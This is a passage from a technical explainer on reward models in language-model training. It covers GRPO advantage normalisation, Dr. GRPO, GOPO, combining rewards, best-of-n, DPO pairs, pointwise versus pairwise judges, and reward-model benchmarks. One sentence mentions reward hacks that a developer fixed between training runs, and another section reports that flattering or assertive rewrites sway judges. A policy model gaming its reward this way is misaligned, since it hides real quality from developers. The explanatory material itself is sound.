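That averaging introduces a length bias. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, the update pushes down each token of a 100-token answer with a weight of 0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer with a weight of 0.001. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. For good answers the incentive is reversed, since shorter ones get a stronger push per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. When they divided by a constant instead,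 a 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote much shorter wrong answers to mathematics problems. This change is worth making first when the reward model already favours length, because the two biases can reinforce each other.

Current software differs from the 2024 formula in several ways. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the default loss in this widely used open-source implementation divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which reduces the length bias but doesn't remove it. Another option divides by a constant instead. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, lets probabilities rise by more than they can fall, and PyTorch lists the recommended limits as 28% up and 20% down. Group Sequence Policy Optimization computes one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token.

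Hugging Face's trainer also sets $\beta$ to 0 by default, which turns off the KL penalty. The documentation justifies this with studies of reasoning models. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that developers typically train these models with rule-based checkers, so a developer who uses a reward model should choose $\beta$ deliberately.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Suppose a reward model gives four responses 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. The mean is 0.715 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Another group scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.335. Its advantages are exactly the same, although the gaps between its scores are 30 times as large. (Programs that divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation get ±1.16 and ±0.39 for both groups.)

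More generally, replacing every score $r$ for a prompt $x$ with $a(x)\,r+c(x)$, with $a(x) > 0$, doesn't change the advantages. Subtracting the mean removes $c(x)$, and dividing removes $a(x)$. Removing $a(x)$ helps if the reward model spreads its scores more widely on some prompts than on others for no good reason. It does harm if the scores are close together because the responses are about equally good.

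In that case the advantages mostly reflect errors in the scores. Random errors add noise to the updates but don't push the policy in a consistent direction over many prompts. This noise can be large when the rewards are close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of randomness in the rewards, the minimum noise variance of the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so reducing their standard deviation to a tenth raises that minimum 100-fold. Consistent errors are more dangerous because they don't average out. If a reward model adds 0.01 for each extra paragraph, then on every prompt where the responses are otherwise equal, length alone determines a full-sized update.

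An unusually high or low score, by contrast, hides real differences. Suppose three responses score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and a fourth gets −8 because its format is invalid. The advantages are 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 and −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid the invalid format but learns almost nothing about which of the other three is best. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, which is 1.73 for a group of four. A more severe penalty therefore barely strengthens the push against the bad response but further shrinks the differences among the good ones, so a penalty just below the lowest normal score works better.

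In a fully tied group, every $r_i-\bar r$ is zero, so there is no update. With pass-or-fail rewards, a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ produces a tied group with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would tie. DAPO replaces tied groups with newly sampled ones, which keeps the batch full but uses more compute. An all-or-nothing rubric has the same problem. Scalar reward models almost never give exact ties, even when the responses are equally good. A pass-or-fail checker would produce no update from such a group, but a scalar model produces a full-sized one from differences in the third decimal place.

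Scores averaged from several votes fall between these cases. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items and tried rewarding each recommendation by the share of people who had named it. When only one recommendation in a group matched anyone, it got the same advantage whether it matched one person out of 40 or all 40. One run with a 3-billion-parameter model diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally with the same reward once the researchers controlled the length of its lists, so dividing by the spread of the group's scores wasn't the only cause.

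### Centring without dividing

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues combine this with a constant length divisor and call the resulting method Dr. GRPO. The scores from 0.70 to 0.73 then give advantages of ±0.005 and ±0.015, and the scores from 0.1 to 1.0 give ±0.15 and ±0.45, so the second group now affects the policy 30 times as much as the first. Gnani.AI used the same centring for the same reason when training its judge.

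Without the division, the reward's scale matters. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies every advantage by 10, which makes a fixed KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the advantages. A developer who changes the reward model may have to retune $\beta$ and the learning rate.

Centring alone also gives difficult prompts less influence. With pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average directions for correct and incorrect responses. Under Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. If the policy solves a prompt once in a group of eight responses, the multiplier is 66% as large as for an evenly split prompt under GRPO, but 44% under Dr. GRPO. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, which used no language model, GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO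 stalled.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation for a different reason. They prove that when a program marks answers right or wrong and only one answer is correct, the curvature of a prompt's objective is small wherever its reward variance is small. Gradient methods can safely take larger steps where curvature is low, so the division automatically adjusts the step size. On mathematics problems, dividing worked better for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training, but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. The argument doesn't apply directly to a reward model, whose scores can be close together simply because of how it was trained.

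*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found similarly little effect in short runs with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, two runs of Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The gap between the methods is about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs, so the choice seems to matter little on checkable problems. With learned scores, a narrow spread is more likely to be noise, which is a reason to prefer centring alone.

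A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, recommends this. If a batch held only the two example groups, its standard deviation would be 0.25, and the advantages would be ±0.02 and ±0.06 for the close scores and ±0.60 and ±1.79 for the spread-out ones. The advantages no longer depend on the reward's units, and the 30-fold difference between the groups is preserved.

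With a Bradley–Terry reward model, however, the batch's standard deviation includes the differences between prompts' arbitrary constants. If those differences are large, they shrink all the advantages by an amount that depends on the mix of prompts. Subtracting each group's mean before computing the batch's standard deviation avoids this.

### Ranks in place of scores

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) goes the other way and discards the sizes of the gaps entirely. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is better at ordering responses than at measuring how far apart they are. The highest-scoring response in a group gets an advantage of 2, the lowest gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced:

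$$A_i=2-\frac{4(k_i-1)}{G-1}$$

where $k_i$ is the response's rank, starting from 1. A group of four always gets 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.

Using ranks handles outliers well. In the group with the invalid format, the three valid responses would get advantages of −0.67, 0.67 and 2 instead of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60, so the differences between them would affect the update again. But it makes the problem of close scores slightly worse, because scores from 0.70 to 0.73 now get larger advantages than they do under GRPO. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies such small gaps, so it suits a reward model that orders responses reliably even when their scores are close. Wang and colleagues argue in *RRC* that differences in reward should instead be proportional to differences in quality, so that large improvements produce large updates.

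Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts, chat and follow instructions. Each training step used 8 responses to each of 128 prompts, scored by open scalar reward models, mostly an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. GPT-5 then compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO policies on five criteria, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the response that did better on most of them won.

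With the 8-billion-parameter policy, GOPO won 52 to 61% of summarisation comparisons, depending on the training step and the sampling temperature. In chat it won 46 to 59%, and in 5 of 24 settings it won less than half. At the end of training, its win rate averaged 54% across all three model sizes, both tasks and all temperatures. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and at that point its responses were about as good as the final GRPO policy's.

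Larger updates may explain part of GOPO's speed. Its average squared advantage is $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ times GRPO's, or 1.7 times for a group of eight. Choi and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods and found that the KL divergence rose faster under GOPO, so at the same step GOPO's policy has moved further than GRPO's. Comparing them at equal KL divergence, or with a learning rate tuned for each method, would show how much of the gain comes from ranks.

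GOPO also needs a rule for ties, since the formula gives every response a different rank. If a rubric gives four responses the same score and the program ranks them in sampling order, the first gets 2 and the last gets −2. Giving tied responses the average of their ranks avoids this, and a fully tied group then gets no update.

### Combining several rewards

Developers often reward more than one thing, such as helpfulness and a valid format. The usual method adds the rewards and normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward within the group, adds the resulting advantages and rescales the sum across the batch.

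The choice can change which responses the policy learns to favor. Suppose the four responses to the career question score 8, 6, 6 and 4 for helpfulness, and all but the first have a valid format, worth 1 point. The table shows the advantages before any rescaling across the batch.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Format | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
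| Advantage, adding first | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | −1.61 |
| Advantage, normalising first | −0.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.84 |

Adding the scores before normalising them makes the most helpful response more probable despite its invalid format, because helpfulness has the wider range. Normalising first makes that response less probable. Which result is right depends on how the two scales relate. If the developer considers a valid format worth 1 point of helpfulness, adding first gives the intended trade-off. If the scales are unrelated, the one with the larger numbers dominates the sum.

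Liu, Dong and colleagues object to adding rewards before normalising them, mainly because this loses information. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, totals of 0 and 1 give the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2, even though a total of 2 means the response passed both tests. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that different mixtures of rewards collapse into the same advantage. Some of this loss is intended, since two responses with the same weighted total should get the same advantage if the weights express what the developer wants. Normalising each reward separately also magnifies small differences in every reward, so a style score that varies by 0.01 gains as much influence as a correctness score that varies by 1.

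In experiments, normalising the rewards before adding them did modestly better than adding them first. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format, and averaged five runs. Normalising first gave 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% of responses in the correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for adding first. When they added first and subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% but no response had the correct format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format probably contributed too little to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation would have enlarged the format differences in groups where all the calls were equally correct. Subtracting only the mean is therefore risky when a small reward is added to a large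 one.

Adjusting weights was an unreliable way to prioritise one reward over another. In a mathematics task with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens, the policies quickly learned to write short answers and at first became less accurate. Halving the weight on length barely changed how many answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With the rewards normalised separately, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a competition mathematics test, from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. When one reward matters only if another is earned, developers should build that condition into the reward instead of searching for the right weights.

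### Best-of-n selection

A reward model can also improve responses without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates $n$ responses to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If 10% of the policy's responses are good and the reward model always scores them above the others, the user gets a good one 34% of the time with $n=4$ and 81% with $n=16$.

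Only the order of the scores matters, so $c(x)$ and the scale have no effect. Small errors also do less harm than in GRPO. Choosing a response scored 0.73 over an equally good one scored 0.72 does not hurt the user, whereas GRPO would train the policy on the difference. However, a larger $n$ makes it more likely that the chosen response is one whose score is too high.

Best-of-n requires extra computation for every request, since sampling 16 responses takes 16 times as much generation, plus the scoring. It is enough when requests are few or valuable, or when the developer can't change the policy's weights. For heavier use, the developer can fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, which moves the extra computation into training. Best-of-n also rarely finds a good response if the policy almost never writes one. If only 1% of responses are good, 16 samples include at least one good response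 just 15% of the time.

### Building pairs for DPO

Direct preference optimization uses the scores to build a fixed training set. The developer samples several responses per prompt from the reference policy and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The method then rests on a fact about the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

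where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.5$, this gives odds of $e^2$ to 1, which is the 88% that maximised the objective. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so like $c(x)$ it disappears when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

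$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the higher-scoring response and $y_l$ the lower-scoring one. Training needs no value model and no further scoring.

The loss depends on which response scored higher but not on the size of the gap, so a pair scored 0.73 and 0.70 counts as much as one scored 1.0 and 0.1. A developer should discard pairs whose gap falls below a threshold. The threshold has to allow for the large errors that come with picking the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a judge's grades for the same response vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest and lowest grades of 16 equally good responses would differ by about 1.8 points on average. Grading the two selected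 responses again, and keeping the pair only if the gap remains, removes much of this error but requires two more evaluations.

DPO is most attractive when scoring takes a lot of compute time. Eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts require 80,000 scores, while 500 rounds of online training at the 4,096 responses per round used in *Step 3.5 Flash* require about 2 million. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist judge took 92 hours to score its training pairs, so it would be hard to use online at that scale.

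A fixed set of pairs is enough when the reference policy already writes good responses sometimes and needs to do so more consistently. As training moves the policy away from the responses in the pairs, the pairs become less informative about its current mistakes. The developer can then sample and score new pairs from the updated policy and train again. Online reinforcement learning does this at every step, and the extra sampling and scoring is worthwhile when the desired behaviour is rare at first and the policy has to reach it through partial improvements.

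## Choosing between absolute scores and comparisons

A developer who uses a judge in GRPO can have it score each response alone, compare each response with an *anchor response* written in advance, or compare the responses in the group with one another. The policy update needs one number per response, so comparisons have to be converted into a number, which can be the strength of a verdict or a count of wins.

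A reward based on a fixed anchor is close to a pointwise reward because it depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the other candidates. When responses are compared within a group, the same response can earn a higher reward if the others are weaker.

### Scores that bunch together

The main complaint about scoring each response on its own is that similar responses get almost the same score. When Reflection trained Beam on open-ended conversation, pointwise scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that plan trips and write research reports. As the policy improved, scores on a scale of 0 to 1 clustered in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9.

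GRPO rescales the scores in each group, so a narrow range of scores is harmful only when the judge's errors don't shrink along with the differences between responses. The rescaling then enlarges the errors as much as the real differences. Zhang and colleagues scored the responses to one example query many times and found that a response's score varied about as much between evaluations as the scores varied across the group.

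Compression also matters when the reward combines quality scores with other terms. Reflection subtracted a penalty for long answers. If quality scores span only a quarter of the scale, a fixed penalty counts four times as much relative to quality as it would if they spanned the whole scale.

### Probability collapse

The probability that a judge assigns to "this response is better" can turn a comparison into a fine-grained score. Reflection tried the preference logits, the raw values behind these probabilities, and found that they saturated during training. Responses received nearly the maximum reward even when they were only marginally better than the anchor, or no better at all.

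Written reasoning probably pushes a judge's scores toward the extremes. Wang and colleagues, who developed the ranking method RRC, trained a judge to reason about a single response and then label its quality. Their score, the probability of the positive label, was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, above 0.9 in 46.0%, and in between in only 11.7%. As with written grades, the reasoning has largely determined the answer before the judge picks a label, so the probability gives little information about how good the response is. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the same loss of spread often made judges less accurate.

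Collapse therefore affects pointwise scores and comparisons alike. A response slightly better than the anchor might get 0.98 and a far better one 0.99.

### Beam's anchored verdict

For Beam, Reflection replaced both kinds of score with a verdict in words. The judge compares the policy's final answer with one anchor, using the nine-attribute rubric, and picks one of five levels from "strongly disfavored" to "strongly favored". The training system converts the level to a number from 0 to 1. If the levels are evenly spaced, a slight win scores 0.75 and a clear win scores 1, whereas saturated logits would give both nearly 1.

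The anchor sets the difficulty of the task. Reflection found that the policy beat anchors from weak models from the start and had surpassed those from mid-sized models by the end of training. If the judge could only output "win" or "lose", a policy that beat the anchor 95% of the time would win with all eight responses in 66% of groups, and those groups would produce no update. Using five levels instead of two delays this problem but doesn't remove it.

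To choose the anchors, Reflection had several models answer each prompt and put the answers in a fixed order of priority. It kept the first answer that passed checks that its claims were accurate and up to date, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no answer passed. Without these checks, a judge might mark down a correct response for contradicting a mistaken anchor.

Judges also have *position bias*, a tendency to favor a response because it comes first or second. For each prompt, Reflection kept the policy's response in the same position in every comparison in the group. Suppose the policy's responses come first and the judge favors the first response by one level. Verdicts that should be 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 become 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, but subtracting the group's average leaves the advantages unchanged. If the order varied within the group, some responses would gain a level just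 from their position.

The bias doesn't fully cancel at the ends of the scale. If it added 0.25 to each verdict, up to the maximum of 1, verdicts of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1 would become 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and the best response would tie with two others. This is another reason to avoid easy anchors. Zhang and colleagues judge each pair in both orders and add the scores, which takes twice as many calls. RRC assigns the order at random, so the bias adds noise that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

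Reflection reports that the anchored verdicts worked better than pointwise scores or logits, but does not say by how much. Human raters preferred the finished model to GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.3% of the time, close to the 56.5% predicted by the company's automated tests. This agreement is good evidence that the judge used in those tests is reliable, but weaker evidence for anchored rewards, because the company also switched to stronger judges and fixed reward hacks between training runs.

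### Counting wins

Wang and colleagues argue in *RRC* that a reward should preserve both order, so that a better response always gets a higher reward, and margin, so that the difference between two rewards is proportional to the difference in quality. Because collapsed probabilities lose the margin, RRC ignores them and counts wins instead.

In one version, the judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response earns

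$$r(x,y_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[y_i\succ y_j]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y_i\succ y_j]$ is 1 if the judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor of 0.1. In the other version, the reference policy writes $n$ anchors $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for each prompt before training, and a response earns

$$r(x,y_i)=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[y_i\succ a_k]$$

The first version probably doesn't preserve margin, although Wang and colleagues say that both versions do. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 2, and the judge always picks the better of any two. They win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, so the 0.1 gap between the top two counts as much as the 6.8 gap between the bottom two. When the verdicts within a group are consistent, they contain only the ranking, as in GOPO.

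Comparing responses with anchors does preserve information about margin. Against six anchors with qualities of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the same four responses win 6, 6, 6 and 0 comparisons. These counts show the large gap, but the top three responses tie. Comparing responses with one another gives a finer order, because anchors can't separate responses that fall between the same two anchors.

#### Cyclic preferences

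Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each response then has one win, so counting wins leaves them tied.

RRC resolves such cycles with the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair, and A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 of the 24 votes, and every other ranking contradicts at least 10. In practice, RRC uses a faster approximation that accepts results from most to least lopsided, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Each response then receives $\alpha$ times the number of responses ranked below it, which here gives A 0.2, B 0.1 and C 0.

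When Wang and colleagues removed this step, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 0.6 points with 3-billion-parameter models and 1.9 points with 8-billion-parameter ones. The anchored version doesn't need the step because the judge never compares two of the policy's responses directly.

#### What RRC gained

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of eight responses and used eight anchors per prompt in the anchored version. The table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The percentages are win rates against GPT-4 responses, and GPT-5 graded most of them.

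| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating one reference response | 35.8% | 7.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins over eight anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins over eight anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 11.2% | 11.8 hours |

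The paper's main gains are from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2. The 8.0% comes from a version of the probability method without written reasoning. The Arena-Hard gain amounts to about 16 more wins on 500 prompts.

These gains show that counting wins over several opponents is a better use of comparisons than the probability of beating one. They don't show that comparing responses is better than scoring them alone, since the 35.8% baseline already compares each response with a reference. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole difference. With 3-billion-parameter judges and equal numbers of calls, repeated comparisons with the single reference reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while counting wins reached 36.4% within the group and 35.8% with anchors. These runs didn't test a judge that grades single responses, since their only pointwise scorer was the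 scalar model.

### What absolute scores preserve

An absolute score doesn't depend on the rest of the group, so it can also help a developer filter training data or follow progress. Win counts in a group of eight always average 3.5, whether the policy is improving or getting worse. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked their comparison rewards only to check that the reward computation was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark. Anchored rewards can rise as the policy improves, but they stop being a useful measure of progress once the policy beats the anchor nearly every time.

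Absolute scores also can't form cycles, because numbers always have an order. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found contradictory preferences in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. When the researchers showed the judges three responses at once and then replaced one, the judges reversed their order for the other two in 7 to 17% of cases.

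#### Sensitivity to irrelevant features

In their main experiment, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style could change which response a model prefers. They recorded the preferences of four open models on pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversations. Another model then rewrote each losing response to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on absolute scores, and the results were similar for all three styles.

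Absolute scores might seem robust only because they are coarse, since a judge that rarely scores two responses differently is also hard to sway. When both responses in a pair followed every formatting instruction, the judges gave them the same score from 1 to 7 in 85 to 93% of cases. In pairwise comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

A further test makes this explanation less likely. Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke at least one of them, and made the worse response more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions, but accuracy with absolute scores barely changed. So the absolute scores did reflect real differences in quality. Ties between equally good responses are also useful, because they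 keep GRPO from training the model on a meaningless preference.

It's less clear that the weakness applies to judges trained for the task. The four models gave their verdicts without first writing an explanation, and the researchers didn't use them to train a policy. PaTaRM's trained judge did better when it saw two responses than when it saw one, even on RM-Bench, which includes attractively styled wrong answers. A developer can repeat the rewriting test on the judge they plan to use before choosing a method.

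### The cost for a group of 16

The table lists how many judge calls each method needs for one prompt with 16 responses. It also lists how many responses the judge reads, since each comparison call contains two.

| Method | Judge calls | Responses read |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 16 | 16 |
| Compare each with one anchor | 16 | 32 |
| Compare each with the next response | 16 | 32 |
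| Knockout tournament with seeding | 30 | 60 |
| Compare each with four anchors | 64 | 128 |
| Compare all pairs | 120 | 240 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparison calls, and taking eight votes multiplies it by eight. A fair alternative to comparing all pairs is to score each response seven times and average the scores, which takes 112 calls.

Using anchors takes fewer calls than comparing every pair only when there are fewer than $(m-1)/2$ anchors per prompt, where $m$ is the group size. That means at most three anchors for a group of 8 and seven for a group of 16. RRC's main runs used eight anchors and 64 comparisons per prompt, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair in a group of eight.

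For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had the judge compare each response only with the next one in a circle, which reduced the number of calls from 120 to 16. A mediocre response can then do well if both its neighbours are poor. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA compared all pairs to improve the quality of the training signal.

A knockout tournament is a compromise, but its ranking depends on the draw. If the pairings for 16 responses are random, the two best meet before the final 47% of the time, and the loser ranks too low. Zhang and colleagues generate one of the responses by always taking the most probable token, and use it as an anchor. They compare the other 15 with it to get a rough order, then arrange the bracket to keep strong responses apart in the early rounds. *ArenaFlow* (2026) turns the final ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst,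 so this method also discards how much better one response is than another.

Yang and colleagues compared these approaches in training. Their 7-billion-parameter policy wrote research reports in groups of eight, and a 72-billion-parameter judge either scored each report individually, compared every pair in a group, or ran repeated tournaments with a new random draw each time. After one pass through the data, the policies trained with five pointwise methods averaged 39.0 on Deep Research Bench, compared with 46.3 for comparing all pairs and 52.3 for the best tournament method.

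The lead of comparisons over pointwise scoring was less clear after a second training pass. The best pointwise method, GDPO with separate scores for each criterion, reached 50.7, comparing all pairs reached 50.6, and the best of ten tournament settings reached 55.1. Each result comes from a single run, and the scores moved erratically. Between the two passes, the policy trained with three tournaments per prompt fell from 52.3 to 47.8, while the one trained with four rose from 46.3 to 55.0. The same judge model supplied the rewards and graded the benchmark. The experiment suggests that comparisons speed up early learning, but it does not show that they reliably produce a better final policy.

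The running times differed more than the number of calls would suggest. The pointwise runs took 11.5 hours on average, and the all-pairs run took 88.6. A single tournament needed 7 calls per prompt, one fewer than pointwise scoring, but its run took 59.7 hours. Each call contained two long reports, and every round had to wait for the previous one. Timing a few training steps would give a developer a better estimate of the running time than counting calls.

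Training a specialised pointwise judge can also save time overall. In Song and colleagues' experiments, IRPM's judge took 22 hours longer to train than its pairwise competitor, but the reinforcement learning that followed took 61 hours less.

### When to use each method

A good first step is to score one group of responses several times. If scores differ much more between responses than between repeated evaluations of the same response, comparisons add little. Scores are most likely to show this pattern when the judge can check each response on its own, as with correctness, safety or explicit requirements. Absolute scores are also better when a developer needs them to filter data, or when groups are large and the judge is slow.

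If the judge's noise hides the differences between responses, the simplest remedy is to average a few evaluations. If that isn't enough, comparing responses with an anchor is worth trying, particularly for open-ended conversation, where quality is easier to judge beside an example. The anchor should be accurate and hard to beat, and the developer should replace it once most responses beat it. Comparing a response with several anchors of different quality gives more information than comparing it repeatedly with one.

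Comparing all pairs makes the most sense for small groups of short responses that are too similar for anchors to separate. The judge should first pass the rewriting test, because a preference for confident wording can decide the whole ranking when responses are nearly equal in quality.

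## Testing a reward model before training on it

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the result. This costs too much to repeat for every candidate, so developers first check how well each candidate ranks responses whose quality they already know.

### What the benchmarks measure

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better response $y_w$ gets a higher score than the worse one $y_l$:

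$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test pairs. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". This counts as a correct ranking, though the gap is only 0.01. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66, higher than the correct sentence, which counts as an error.

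RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a good and a bad response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In 2024 the best reward model averaged 70.1% overall. On the hard comparisons, in which the bad response has the more elaborate style, it averaged 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. Scores have since risen. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at 82.6% overall and 70.1% on the hard comparisons, and Gnani.AI's judge reached 90.8% overall.

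*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the score expected from guessing. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick one good response out of four, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. A model that ranked the good response above each bad one 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pick it only 51% of the time. The best model tested averaged 84.1%, but scored 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". One of the six domains also tests the size of the gaps between scores. Its prompts have several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow", and a model gets full credit only if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

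JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer to a hard question. To build it, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (*JudgeBench*, 2024) had GPT-4o answer each question several times and paired a right answer with a wrong one, so both have the same style. Judges that compare responses see each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors. Such a judge would score 25% if it guessed independently each time, while a pointwise model that guessed would score 50%. Reward models originally scored 59 to 64%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and IRPM later reached 74.6% with one evaluation per response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a version with 270 further pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three benchmarks were still in use in October 2026, when *RM-OPD* reported results on them.

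The fourth benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes closest to the conditions of training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) combined 16,038 human votes between chatbot responses with 2,555 prompts that each have 32 responses from a single model. A program marked each of these responses right or wrong. The task was hard for the reward models of the time. On pairs of one right and one wrong response, the best model averaged 69% accuracy.

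### How well benchmark scores predict a trained policy

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO and 17 different reward models, very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60. Some of the top-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading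 the finished reward model.

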